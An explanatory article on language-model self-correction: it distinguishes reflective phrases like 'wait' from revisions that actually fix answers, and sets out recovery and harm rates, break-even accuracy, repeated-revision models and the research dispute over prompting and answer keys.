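# Performed self-correction and functional answer revision in language models

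## What separates the language of self-correction from a corrected answer?

In research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, self-correction means a model's revision of an answer it has already produced. These revisions often come with recognisable language, such as "wait, let me check that" partway through a calculation, or an apology and a promise of a better answer when a user objects. The same words may be followed by a better answer, the same answer or a worse one. The wording and the answer therefore need separate measurements, but researchers have more than once counted the wording and reported it as correction.

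A small problem shows how the language of self-correction can appear without a corrected answer, and the reverse. Theatre tickets cost £14 each, and the box office adds a £3 booking fee once per order. What do six tickets cost? The right answer is £87, which is six times £14 plus the £3 fee. The tempting wrong answer is £102, which charges the fee on every ticket. Here are four invented replies.

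| Reply | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Each ticket comes to £17, so six cost £102. Wait, the fee applies once per order. 84 + 3 = 87. The answer is £87." | wrong | right |
| "Each ticket comes to £17, so six cost £102. Wait, let me check that. 6 × 17 = 102. Yes, the answer is £102." | wrong | wrong |
| "Each ticket comes to £17, so six cost £102. The fee applies once per order. 84 + 3 = 87. The answer is £87." | wrong | right |
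| "Six tickets cost £84, and the fee makes it £87. Wait, every ticket needs the fee. 6 × 17 = 102. The answer is £102." | right | wrong |

Reflective markers are words or phrases used to announce checking or reconsideration, such as "wait" and "let me check that". Three of the replies contain at least one. Two of the replies end in the right answer, and one of those has no marker.

Performed self-correction is language of checking or reconsidering that does not make the final answer more likely to be right. "Performed" does not imply intent to deceive. Functional revision tends to turn wrong answers into right ones and to leave right answers alone, whatever words accompany it. Both definitions describe tendencies, so a single reply cannot establish either. The reply that rechecks 6 × 17 looks like performed self-correction because the multiplication was already correct and the mistake was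 in reading the fee, which the reply did not recheck. However, the same model might catch the same mistake nine times in ten.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Suppose a model had started from £87, written "wait, let me check that", redone the sum and got £87 again. The check would still have been useful, even though it found no error and left the answer unchanged.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) prints the working of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on a school problem. The problem says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and asks how many bolts it takes in total. The model reaches the correct answer, 3. It then writes "wait" and goes over the wording again, writes "hold on" and "alternatively" as it considers other readings, and comes back to 3 each time. We can't tell from the text alone whether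 this checking was useful. We would also need to know what the same checking does when the model's first answer is wrong, such as 4.

A test of self-correction has to check, over many items, whether the model changes its wrong answers and keeps its right ones. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out the four possible outcomes of revision: a right answer can stay right or turn wrong, and a wrong answer can turn right or stay wrong. They reduce these to two abilities, confidence (keeping right answers) and critique (correcting wrong ones). The harm rate measures failures of confidence as the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision. The recovery rate measures critique as the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision.

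Measuring self-correction requires counting both the wrong answers a model fixes and the right answers it spoils. For example, a hypothetical model gets 60 of 100 problems right and then, on review, changes one answer in five regardless of whether it is wrong. It will change 8 of its 40 wrong answers, and some of those will become right. Someone could present these repairs, each preceded by a convincing "wait", as examples of self-correction, even though the model also spoiled 12 right answers.

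In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) test whether revision markers such as "wait" respond to errors. They give a model the opening steps of a solution, and a parallel copy with one arithmetic error inserted, and record whether a marker appears within the next two sentences. They then compare how often markers follow the faulty copies with how often they follow the sound ones. This comparison matters because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would flag every error without distinguishing faulty steps from sound ones. Even a well-placed marker shows only that the model's wording responds to an error, and doesn't show that the model corrects it.

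All of this presupposes that somebody knows the right answer, which is one reason so much of the research uses mathematics.

### How a model comes to write the words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything so far, and picks one. *RASFT* (2026), a paper on training methods, writes the probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* in the standard way, as a product over its tokens:

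$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is all the text before it. In this kind of generation, the model can't delete earlier tokens, so "£102" stays in the text and any correction has to come later. The word "wait" also becomes part of the input for every token after it. It could in principle steer the model towards a check, but it may also have no effect on what follows.

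Reasoning models produce a long stretch of such text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it as synthetic text that a model produces on its way to an answer. Marjanović and colleagues divide DeepSeek-R1's traces into stages. The model restates the problem, works through it to an interim answer, re-examines that answer in one or more further cycles, and then commits to a final answer. The markers cluster at the boundaries between stages, with "wait" or "alternatively" typically opening a new cycle.

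Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) define terms for what happens in those later cycles in *First Try Matters*. A candidate answer is one that appears in the trace before the final answer. Reflection is confirmatory if it ends in the same answer as before, and corrective if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The useful check of £87 and the useless check of £102 are therefore both confirmatory.

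A model gets the habit of writing "wait" partly from two kinds of training that developers apply after the model has learned from ordinary text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The quantity it minimises, in the notation above, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y^{e}_t \mid x, y^{e}_{<t})$$

averaged over the examples, where $y^{e}$ is the example solution. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token that the example contains. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out the catch: every token carries the same weight, although only a few decide whether the answer is right.

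Suppose a model is trained on corrected solutions, each with some wrong working, then "wait", then the right working. "Wait" is easy to predict because it appears in every example, but what follows differs each time, such as a misread fee in one text and a dropped minus sign in the next. The model can reduce its loss by learning the wording, and learning to find the error improves its predictions on only a few more tokens. The examples also usually contain someone else's errors, whereas in use the model has to notice its own. Plain SFT also trains the model to reproduce the wrong working. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last problem by leaving the tokens of incorrect solutions out of the loss, and it builds the examples from the model's own attempts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point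 that demonstrations far from a model's own way of reasoning can produce superficial imitation or memorisation. The loss can therefore fall a good way without the model learning to find errors, although imitation need not stop at the wording.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example solutions. The model produces its own attempts at a problem and a program checks the final answers. In the training of DeepSeek's models, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. (A separate reward covered the format of the response.) The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) shows how a reward becomes a training signal. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, receives the score

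$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely, each as a whole.

A reward for the final answer reinforces wording only if the wording appears in a larger share of right attempts than wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If "wait" occurs once in half of the right attempts and once in half of the wrong ones, then, leaving aside the refinements of the algorithm, two right attempts push the word up by 3.46 and six wrong attempts push it down by the same amount, for a net effect of zero. If "wait" occurred in three of the four right attempts instead, the model would learn to write it more.

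The spread of words like "wait" during training that rewards right answers is weaker evidence of their usefulness than it seems. The reward neither favors nor penalizes empty wording, and the same algorithm penalizes drift from a reference version of the model, which gives old habits some protection. Words that accompany right answers also don't necessarily cause them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, told Science News that every token on the way to a right answer gets the reward, including dead ends. One reply is that sound steps reach right answers more often than unsound ones, so rewarding answers indirectly rewards good steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* offers a theoretical account of how that could work. Even if the account is correct, it concerns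 reasoning in general, and a "wait" that does nothing can persist alongside good reasoning indefinitely. This is a reason for caution about the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported when such words multiplied during the training of an early model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Three settings for revision

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that "self-correction" is a loose term, applied to anything from a model refining its own response unaided to a model working with search engines and code interpreters. Most cases can be sorted by who starts the revision and whether the model receives new information.

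When a model revises its answer within a single trace, it has to start checking without being prompted, at a point where a check would help, and then stop. Zhao and colleagues call this spontaneous self-correction. In their system, the model writes a solution and then a verification that ends in yes or no, and it tries again only after a no.

In revision on request, a second turn tells the model to look again at its finished answer. The request adds no facts about the question, but it is still part of the model's input and can bias the revision. "Find the problems with your answer," for example, presupposes that there are problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that an added prompt of this kind may lead a model away from a good first answer. They call revision without outside feedback intrinsic self-correction, a term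 that fits both a model rereading its own trace and a model responding to a bare request.

When a model revises an answer after outside feedback, part of the credit for the repair belongs to the source of that feedback. A failed software test, a search result or a user who writes "the fee applies once" gives the model information it did not have. In the extreme case, an answer key ends the process as soon as the answer is right, so the model has no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic because the correct answers would not be available in real use.

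*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark called CorrectBench, draws the same distinction between intrinsic and external correction and adds a category for models specially trained to correct. This category cuts across the other two because it is based on how a model acquired an ability rather than on what information the model has when it revises.

How much evidence a changed answer gives a user depends on what prompted the change. If a model gives a price of £87, then apologises and says £102 when the user asks "are you sure?", the user has no new evidence about the price. The user would have some if the model had changed the figure after being shown the box office's terms.

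### Who takes the words as evidence

Many readers take a trace as evidence that the model worked carefully. Science News notes that DeepSeek's model writes in a humanlike tone and mentions where it might check a step, which may lead users to think the text shows how the model actually processes the problem. Researchers draw similar inferences. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) labels an output self-reflective if it contains any term from a list that includes "wait", "recheck" and "try again". *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, defines "self-correction frequency" as the average number of self-correction markers per trace. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) goes further, treating more frequent use of phrases such as "I was wrong" as a sign of greater capacity to recover from errors.

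Of the four ticket replies, the empty check scores highest on a marker count, with two, because it contains both "wait" and "let me check that". The marked repair and the spoiled answer score one each, and the silent repair scores zero. The count describes style accurately, but as a measure of correction it is wrong about three of the four replies. It gives points to the empty check and the spoiled answer, which fix no error, and none to the silent repair, which does fix one.

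The distinction matters more when readers are looking for signs of danger. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls the chain of thought a boon for safety researchers, who use it to check on a model's behaviour, and Kou and colleagues observe that automated monitors and measures of uncertainty now treat revision markers as evidence. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argues that researchers should stop treating these intermediate tokens as human-like thinking because the habit misleads users and produces poor research. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, takes the milder view that a trace can help in assessing an answer without being a complete account of how the model arrived at it. This view fits the ticket problem better. A reader who sees "each ticket comes to £17" can spot the misread fee, so the trace is useful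 for checking the answer whether or not the model ever wrote "wait".

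## How is a change of answer scored?

The recovery and harm rates come from counting the four outcomes of revision. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted them for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model answered each of the 1,319 school maths word problems in the GSM8K test once. Zhang then gave each answer back to the model with an instruction to check it and no new information.

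| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| **Wrong at first** | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

The recovery rate *r* is 381 out of 1,089, or 35.0%. The harm rate *h* is 44 out of 230, or 19.1%. Only the 381 repairs and the 44 spoiled answers affect the model's score. If *a* is the initial accuracy, the repairs make up a share (1 − *a*)*r* of all problems and the spoiled answers a share *ah*, so the change in accuracy is

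$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

For Llama-3.1-8B this is 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, a gain of 25.5 percentage points, from 17.4% to 43.0%. The model also changed almost one in five of its right answers to wrong ones, which can't be seen from the gain alone. Zhang reports 95% intervals of 22.9 to 28.4 points for the gain and 14.2% to 24.3% for the harm rate. The harm rate is less certain because it was measured on only 230 problems.

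The starting accuracy is oddly low. On the same test, Yang and colleagues got 71.0% from Llama-3-8B, the previous model of that size. Zhang's set-up probably made the first answers less accurate. If so, some of the 381 repairs were on problems that the model could already solve.

Many evaluations report only the accuracy before and after revision. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses a result from Huang and colleagues to show that these totals can leave the number of fixed and spoiled answers uncertain. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right, and 183 after reviewing its answers unaided, so it spoiled eight more answers than it fixed. It may have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers and spoiled anywhere from 8 to 17 right ones, which means the recovery rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In a second version of the experiment, an answer key prevented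 the model from revising right answers, and the score rose from 191 to 195. Because the model could not spoil any answers, these totals are enough to show that it fixed exactly four.

### When revising breaks even

Revision raises accuracy when (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *ah*, which is the same as

$$r > \frac{a}{1-a}\,h$$

The fraction is the odds that the first answer is right. Reitich notes that it rises steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. If a model first gets 950 of 1,000 problems right, a harm rate of 1% makes it lose 9.5 correct answers on average. It has only 50 wrong answers to fix, so it needs a recovery rate of 19% to keep its accuracy the same. If the harm rate is above about 5.3%, its accuracy falls even if it fixes all 50 errors.

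Solving the same inequality for *a* gives a break-even accuracy. Revision helps a model that starts below *r*/(*r* + *h*) and hurts one that starts above it. The table applies this to Zhang's counts and to rates from Yang and colleagues. (BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.)

| Model and test | Source | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
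|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | Zhang | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% | +0.2 |

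The two Llama models have the same recovery rate, and the larger one does far less harm. It still loses, because it starts above its break-even accuracy and the smaller model starts far below. (The Phi row needs a caveat: about half of that model's first traces hit a length limit, so it was often revising unfinished work.)

Strong models can revise without losing accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B repairs a much smaller share of its errors than GPT-4 Turbo does, but it still gains slightly from revising because it almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one. At these accuracies, a small drop in the share of right answers spoiled improves the final score more than a large rise in the share of errors repaired.

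### Confidence and critique

Yang and colleagues turn confidence and critique into two scores, the Confidence Level (CL), which is 1 − *h*, and the Critique Score (CS), which is *r*. Accuracy after revision is then a weighted average of the two:

$$a' = a \cdot \text{CL} + (1-a)\cdot \text{CS}$$

They estimate these as probabilities. On tasks such as maths, they sample several pairs of first and revised answers to each question, and on multiple-choice tasks, they read the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

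It matters to keep the recovery rate and the harm rate separate because a prompt can improve one while worsening the other. When Yang and colleagues put the GSM8K questions to Llama-3-8B a second time, its recovery rate was 44.9% and its harm rate 8.3%. A prompt that pushed the model to criticise its answer raised the recovery rate to 47.9%, but it also raised the harm rate to 22.3%. With an initial accuracy of 71.0%, the formula gives a gain of about 7 points for repeating the question and a loss of about 2 for the prompt to criticise.

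For comparing models that start from different places, the same paper offers a single number, the Relative Self-correction Score:

$$\text{RSS} = \frac{a' - a^2}{2a - 2a^2}$$

A score of 0.5 means accuracy did not change. If *a* is a model's initial accuracy, the model scores 0 when it keeps only a share *a* of its right answers and corrects none of the wrong ones, and 1 when it keeps all its right answers and corrects a share *a* of the wrong ones. Llama-3-8B scores 0.67 because its accuracy rises from 71.0% to 78.1% when it is asked again. GPT-4 Turbo finishes higher, at 92.1%, but scores 0.37 because its accuracy falls.

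Yang and colleagues found scores between 0 and 1 in practice, but Llama-3.1-8B scored about 1.39 in Zhang's run. The score exceeds 1 only because the model solved 35% of the problems it had just got wrong, twice its first-attempt success rate on the whole test. This is another reason to suspect that the first attempt understated the model's ability.

### Shares of what?

The 44 spoiled answers are 19.1% of the answers that were right at first (a conditional rate), but only 3.3% of all 1,319 (a joint fraction). Joint fractions make the effect on accuracy easy to calculate, since 28.9% repaired minus 3.3% spoiled gives the 25.5-point gain, allowing for rounding. But they are a poor guide to risk, because a user who already has a right answer from this model has a 19.1% chance of having it spoiled.

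Papers report both conditional rates and joint fractions, sometimes side by side. Zhang tabulates conditional rates for individual models and plots joint fractions when comparing prompts. Dividing the repaired fraction by 1 − *a* and the spoiled fraction by *a* converts joint fractions to conditional rates, but this requires knowing the initial accuracy, *a*.

Conditional rates are also hard to compare across models, because each model's recovery rate describes a different set of errors. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one 16.7%. This doesn't show that the weaker model is better at finding mistakes, because the stronger model had already solved many of the problems that the weaker one could fix on a second look, and its remaining errors may be harder.

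The number of possible answers also affects the recovery rate. On a yes/no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so a model can repair errors on BoolQ without knowing what was wrong. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the general rule in a model of random errors, where a wrong answer that changes at random has a 1/(*k* − 1) probability of becoming right if there are *k* possible answers. A model that changed one answer in five at random would have a harm rate of 20% whatever the format. Its recovery rate would be 20% on yes/no questions, 6.7% with four options, and close to zero when the answer could be any number. A 35% recovery rate is therefore stronger evidence of skill on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, than on BoolQ. On BoolQ, the better evidence is that Llama-3.1-70B changed 35.0% of its wrong answers but only 5.4% of its right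 ones.

### Revising again and again

If one revision took Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4% to 43.0%, what would ten do? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model repeated revision as movement between two states, right and wrong. In each round a right answer turns wrong with probability *h*, and a wrong answer turns right with probability *r*. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain: the next state depends on the current one and on nothing earlier. Accuracy after round *t* is

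$$a_t = (1-h)\,a_{t-1} + r\,(1-a_{t-1})$$

Accuracy settles where repairs and spoiled answers balance, that is, where *r*(1 − *a*) = *ha*. This gives

$$a_\infty = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

which is the break-even accuracy again. The distance still to go shrinks by the same factor every round:

$$a_t = a_\infty - (1-r-h)^t\,(a_\infty - a_0)$$

With Zhang's rates, the long-run accuracy is 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.191), or about 65%, and each round removes a little over half of the remaining distance to that level. The model's accuracy would be 43.0% after one round, then 54.7%, 60.1%, 62.6% and 63.7% after rounds two to five. These are projections, since the experiment had only one round of revision.

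Even if the score stayed at 65%, the model's answers would keep changing. In each round, it would change its answers from right to wrong on about 12% of all the problems and from wrong to right on another 12% or so, about a quarter in total.

The long-run value is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for a model that starts below it. They gave Llama-3-8B starting answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% right, and accuracy converged on the same value each time, which meant that it fell in the runs that started at 100%. An answer key inflates a model's measured accuracy so much because it sets *h* to zero, and under the formula any recovery rate above zero then leads eventually to 100%.

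All of this assumes that *r* and *h* stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues support this assumption for a setting where the model sees only its latest answer. The curve they calculated from a single round of revision closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds, across eight models and eight datasets.

We should still expect the recovery rate to fall, because the answers that are easiest to repair tend to be repaired first. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, of which 50 have a 60% chance of repair in any round and 50 have none. Ignoring harm, the first round repairs 30, a recovery rate of 30%. Only 20 of the remaining 70 are repairable, so the second round repairs 12, or 17%, and the third about 8%. The model is as good at revising as before, since each repairable answer still has a 60% chance of repair.

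Something similar happened with programming tasks in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, where three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly tried to repair their own code in response to feedback. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. More than half of the total improvement came at the first repair. When the models saw only a critique of their latest program, they produced the same wrong program ten times in about 38% of the runs that never recovered. These models had feedback, so the figures don't carry over directly to unaided revision, but they are evidence against a single recovery rate for every task and round.

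The harm rate may also drift. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) studies a loop in which the models themselves decide which answers need more work. The longer right answers stayed in the loop, the worse the models became at recognising them as right.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each problem its own pair of rates. If *r* is larger than *h* for a given problem, then after enough rounds the answer is right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many parallel runs will find it. The paper tests an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. The model had failed on nine of them even with a majority vote over 128 attempts. With repeated revision and voting, it solved five of the nine, one of them after 80 rounds and roughly 10 million tokens. Liu and colleagues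 also found that the vote could succeed when *r* was somewhat smaller than *h*, because right answers all agree while wrong ones vary, a difference that is lost when answers are scored only as "right" or "wrong".

### Do the rates predict new problems?

The accuracy identity always holds for the problems that produced the rates, so a real test has to predict accuracy on other problems. Reitich ran such a test on computer-generated arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. A Mistral model answered each problem alone and then again after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. This is revision with outside help, but the same accounting applies. Reitich estimated the two rates on two batches of problems, then used them with the initial accuracy on a third batch to predict that batch's accuracy after revision.

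When the third batch had the same mix of levels, the prediction was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When Reitich reweighted the batch so that only one level counted, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8. Two rates therefore predict results well on more problems of the same kind, but much less accurately when the mix changes. Separate rates are harder to use on real test sets, which don't come with levels. On GSM8K, Reitich tried question length, sentence count and four other visible features, but they separated the problems only weakly.

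Reitich also checked whether rates from successive steps combine as a Markov chain requires. Mistral revised its answer with Llama's help, and then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Multiplying the probabilities for the two steps gave results close, on average, to those measured across both steps together. But in one group of problems a probability was off by 13 points, so knowing whether an answer is right is not always enough to predict what the next revision will do to it.

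### What a phrase count leaves out

All of these calculations need the model's first and last answers, so they can't start from a count of reflective phrases. An explicit announcement of a change is also a poor substitute for the answers themselves. Zhang instructed Llama-3.1-8B to reply either KEEP or CHANGE, and to include a new answer with CHANGE. It replied CHANGE on 731 problems. The revision repaired 381 answers and spoiled 44, so about 300 of the announced changes did neither, and most of those presumably replaced one wrong answer with another. Yang and colleagues label every answer that starts and ends wrong as "stubborn", but that label doesn't fit cases where the model changed its answer.

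*Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) examines 1,132 responses from a model that reasons about audio, all containing a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me listen again". Another model identified the answer given just before the first such phrase, so that it could be compared with the final answer. Of the 408 answers that were wrong at first, 99 became right, a recovery rate of 24.3%. Of the 724 that were right at first, 56 became wrong, a harm rate of 7.7%. The net gain was 43 correct answers, but it can't be attributed to the phrases because the sample includes no responses without one.

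## Do models improve their answers when asked to look again?

Whether a language model improves its answer when asked to look again depends on the task, the model and the wording of the request. Researchers took some years to establish this because many early experiments gave the second attempt an unfair advantage.

### The early dispute

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a model answers, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. In one of their tests, the model had to write text that included a given set of words. Revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%.

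Huang and colleagues got a smaller gain, from 53.0% to 61.1%, when they repeated the test with the same prompts. They also noticed that the request for feedback described the task more fully than the request for the first answer did. When they put the full instructions into the first request, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. Much of the original gain had come from describing the task more fully in the feedback request.

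Other early gains depended on an answer key. Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts taken mostly from those studies. On GSM8K and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), the model answered, was told to review its answer and find problems with it, and then answered again using what it had found. The procedure was similar for HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. They ran the experiment both with an answer key, stopping as soon as the model's answer was right, and without one.

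| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with an answer key | Revised twice, without a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose when an answer key stopped the model from revising correct answers, and fell without the key. On CommonSenseQA, guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain. The questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first. If it had switched at random to one of the other four options, up to twice per question, and stopped when the key marked it right, it would have scored about 86%.

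Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on the same test halved after one revision. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer biases it towards another option. They conclude that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Kamoi and colleagues argued that researchers were asking three different questions under the name "self-correction": whether a model can improve on the best answer it could have given at first, using only its own abilities; whether it can do so with outside information; and whether revision is better than other methods that use the same amount of computation. Experiments that use an answer key can't answer any of these questions, and those that start with a weak prompt can only help answer the third.

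The positive results shrank considerably when sorted this way. Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models could improve well-prompted answers without outside help, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. They also found wide agreement that models could use reliable feedback, which suggests the difficulty lies in producing it.

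However, revision does not always improve answers that are easy to check. Kamoi and colleagues count the Self-Refine writing test among the easily checked tasks, since a model only has to see whether the required words are there. Yet revision lowered the score on that test once the first prompt was good.

Huang and colleagues compared a debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers, with a majority vote. With nine responses per problem, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%.

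### The case for neutral prompts

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the negative results came from biased prompts and too much randomness. In their example, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

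Researchers tested four models on six sets of questions (five for Llama 3.1). GPT-4's average accuracy was 89.1% before it reviewed its answers. Accuracy fell to 80.5% when GPT-4 was told to find problems, and to 86.7% when it was asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. It rose to 89.7% with a neutral prompt that avoided both terms. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 followed the same pattern, and each gained about one percentage point from the neutral prompt.

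The other part of the argument concerns temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 corrected itself less well as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 was hardly affected. They attribute this to GPT-4 tending to give its reasons before its verdict on its answer, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to give the verdict first, so a random error in the verdict could carry through to the final answer.

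Temperature can't explain all of the earlier losses, because Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 at a temperature of zero, and both lost accuracy. The wording of the prompt seems to matter more. In those runs, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round when it was told to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was told to verify the answer and explain.

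The gains that Liu and colleagues restored are also small, and some may reflect poor first answers. In another test, with three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the largest model gained 14 points on GSM8K. But its first answers had scored only 74.5%, compared with 85.2% for the smallest model, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability lowered the largest model's initial score.

The same paper shows how a second look can make up for an omission in the first prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it did not have to explain its first answer. Reviewing that answer, and giving reasons before a verdict, raised its score to 75.92%, the same as when it explained its reasoning the first time, without revision.

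### What 29 open models did

Zhang's September 2026 study covers 29 open-weight models. It uses BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a test that describes correlations and asks whether a causal claim follows from them. One unaided revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 tested on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 tested on Corr2Cause.

Revision usually had a smaller effect than these counts suggest. On BoolQ and GSM8K, 35 of the 56 scores moved by less than one percentage point. But the larger changes on BoolQ were nearly all losses. Six models lost more than two points, and none gained as much as two.

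The most extreme results probably provide little evidence about reasoning. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing would get about half of these yes/no questions right, so the model must have systematically reversed correct answers or replied in a form the scoring program could not read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

There are also reasons to doubt some of the gains. Llama-3.1-8B's low first score on GSM8K may have inflated its gain, and Qwen2.5-72B also started low, at 40.9%, less than half of what Yang and colleagues measured. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% at first, most likely because about 85% of the questions have the same right answer and these models gave it every time. If so, Qwen3-Coder could have made most of its gain by giving the more common answer more often,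 without getting better at causal inference.

Zhang tested the effect of wording on BoolQ by giving 11 models five different instructions after the same first answers. A neutral instruction asked the model to check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model to keep its answer and two pressed it to switch, with one in each pair more forceful. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Compared with the milder instruction to switch, the more forceful one caused more additional changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These results match Liu and colleagues' finding that neutral wording is safer, but not their finding that it improves accuracy.

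If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could revise only when revision is likely to help. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to select which answers to revise, using information available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence, the length of its reply and whether the answer was in the expected format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%.

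The gates were much less successful elsewhere. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder's gate left accuracy at 56.1%, achieving none of the available gain. Zhang also used a procedure to choose, for each model and task, between never revising, always revising and using the gate. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. Part of the problem is that a model can be unsure of an answer it can't fix, so signs of uncertainty don't show whether a second attempt will help. The gates also need training questions with known answers, and Zhang treats their results as exploratory because the records don't show that every gate was tested on fresh questions.

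### Where a second look helps

A few months earlier, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested five models on six benchmarks, and revision improved the pooled results on all six benchmarks, though not for every model. They chose the tasks because they thought a second pass might help on them, so the result doesn't show that revision helps on most tasks.

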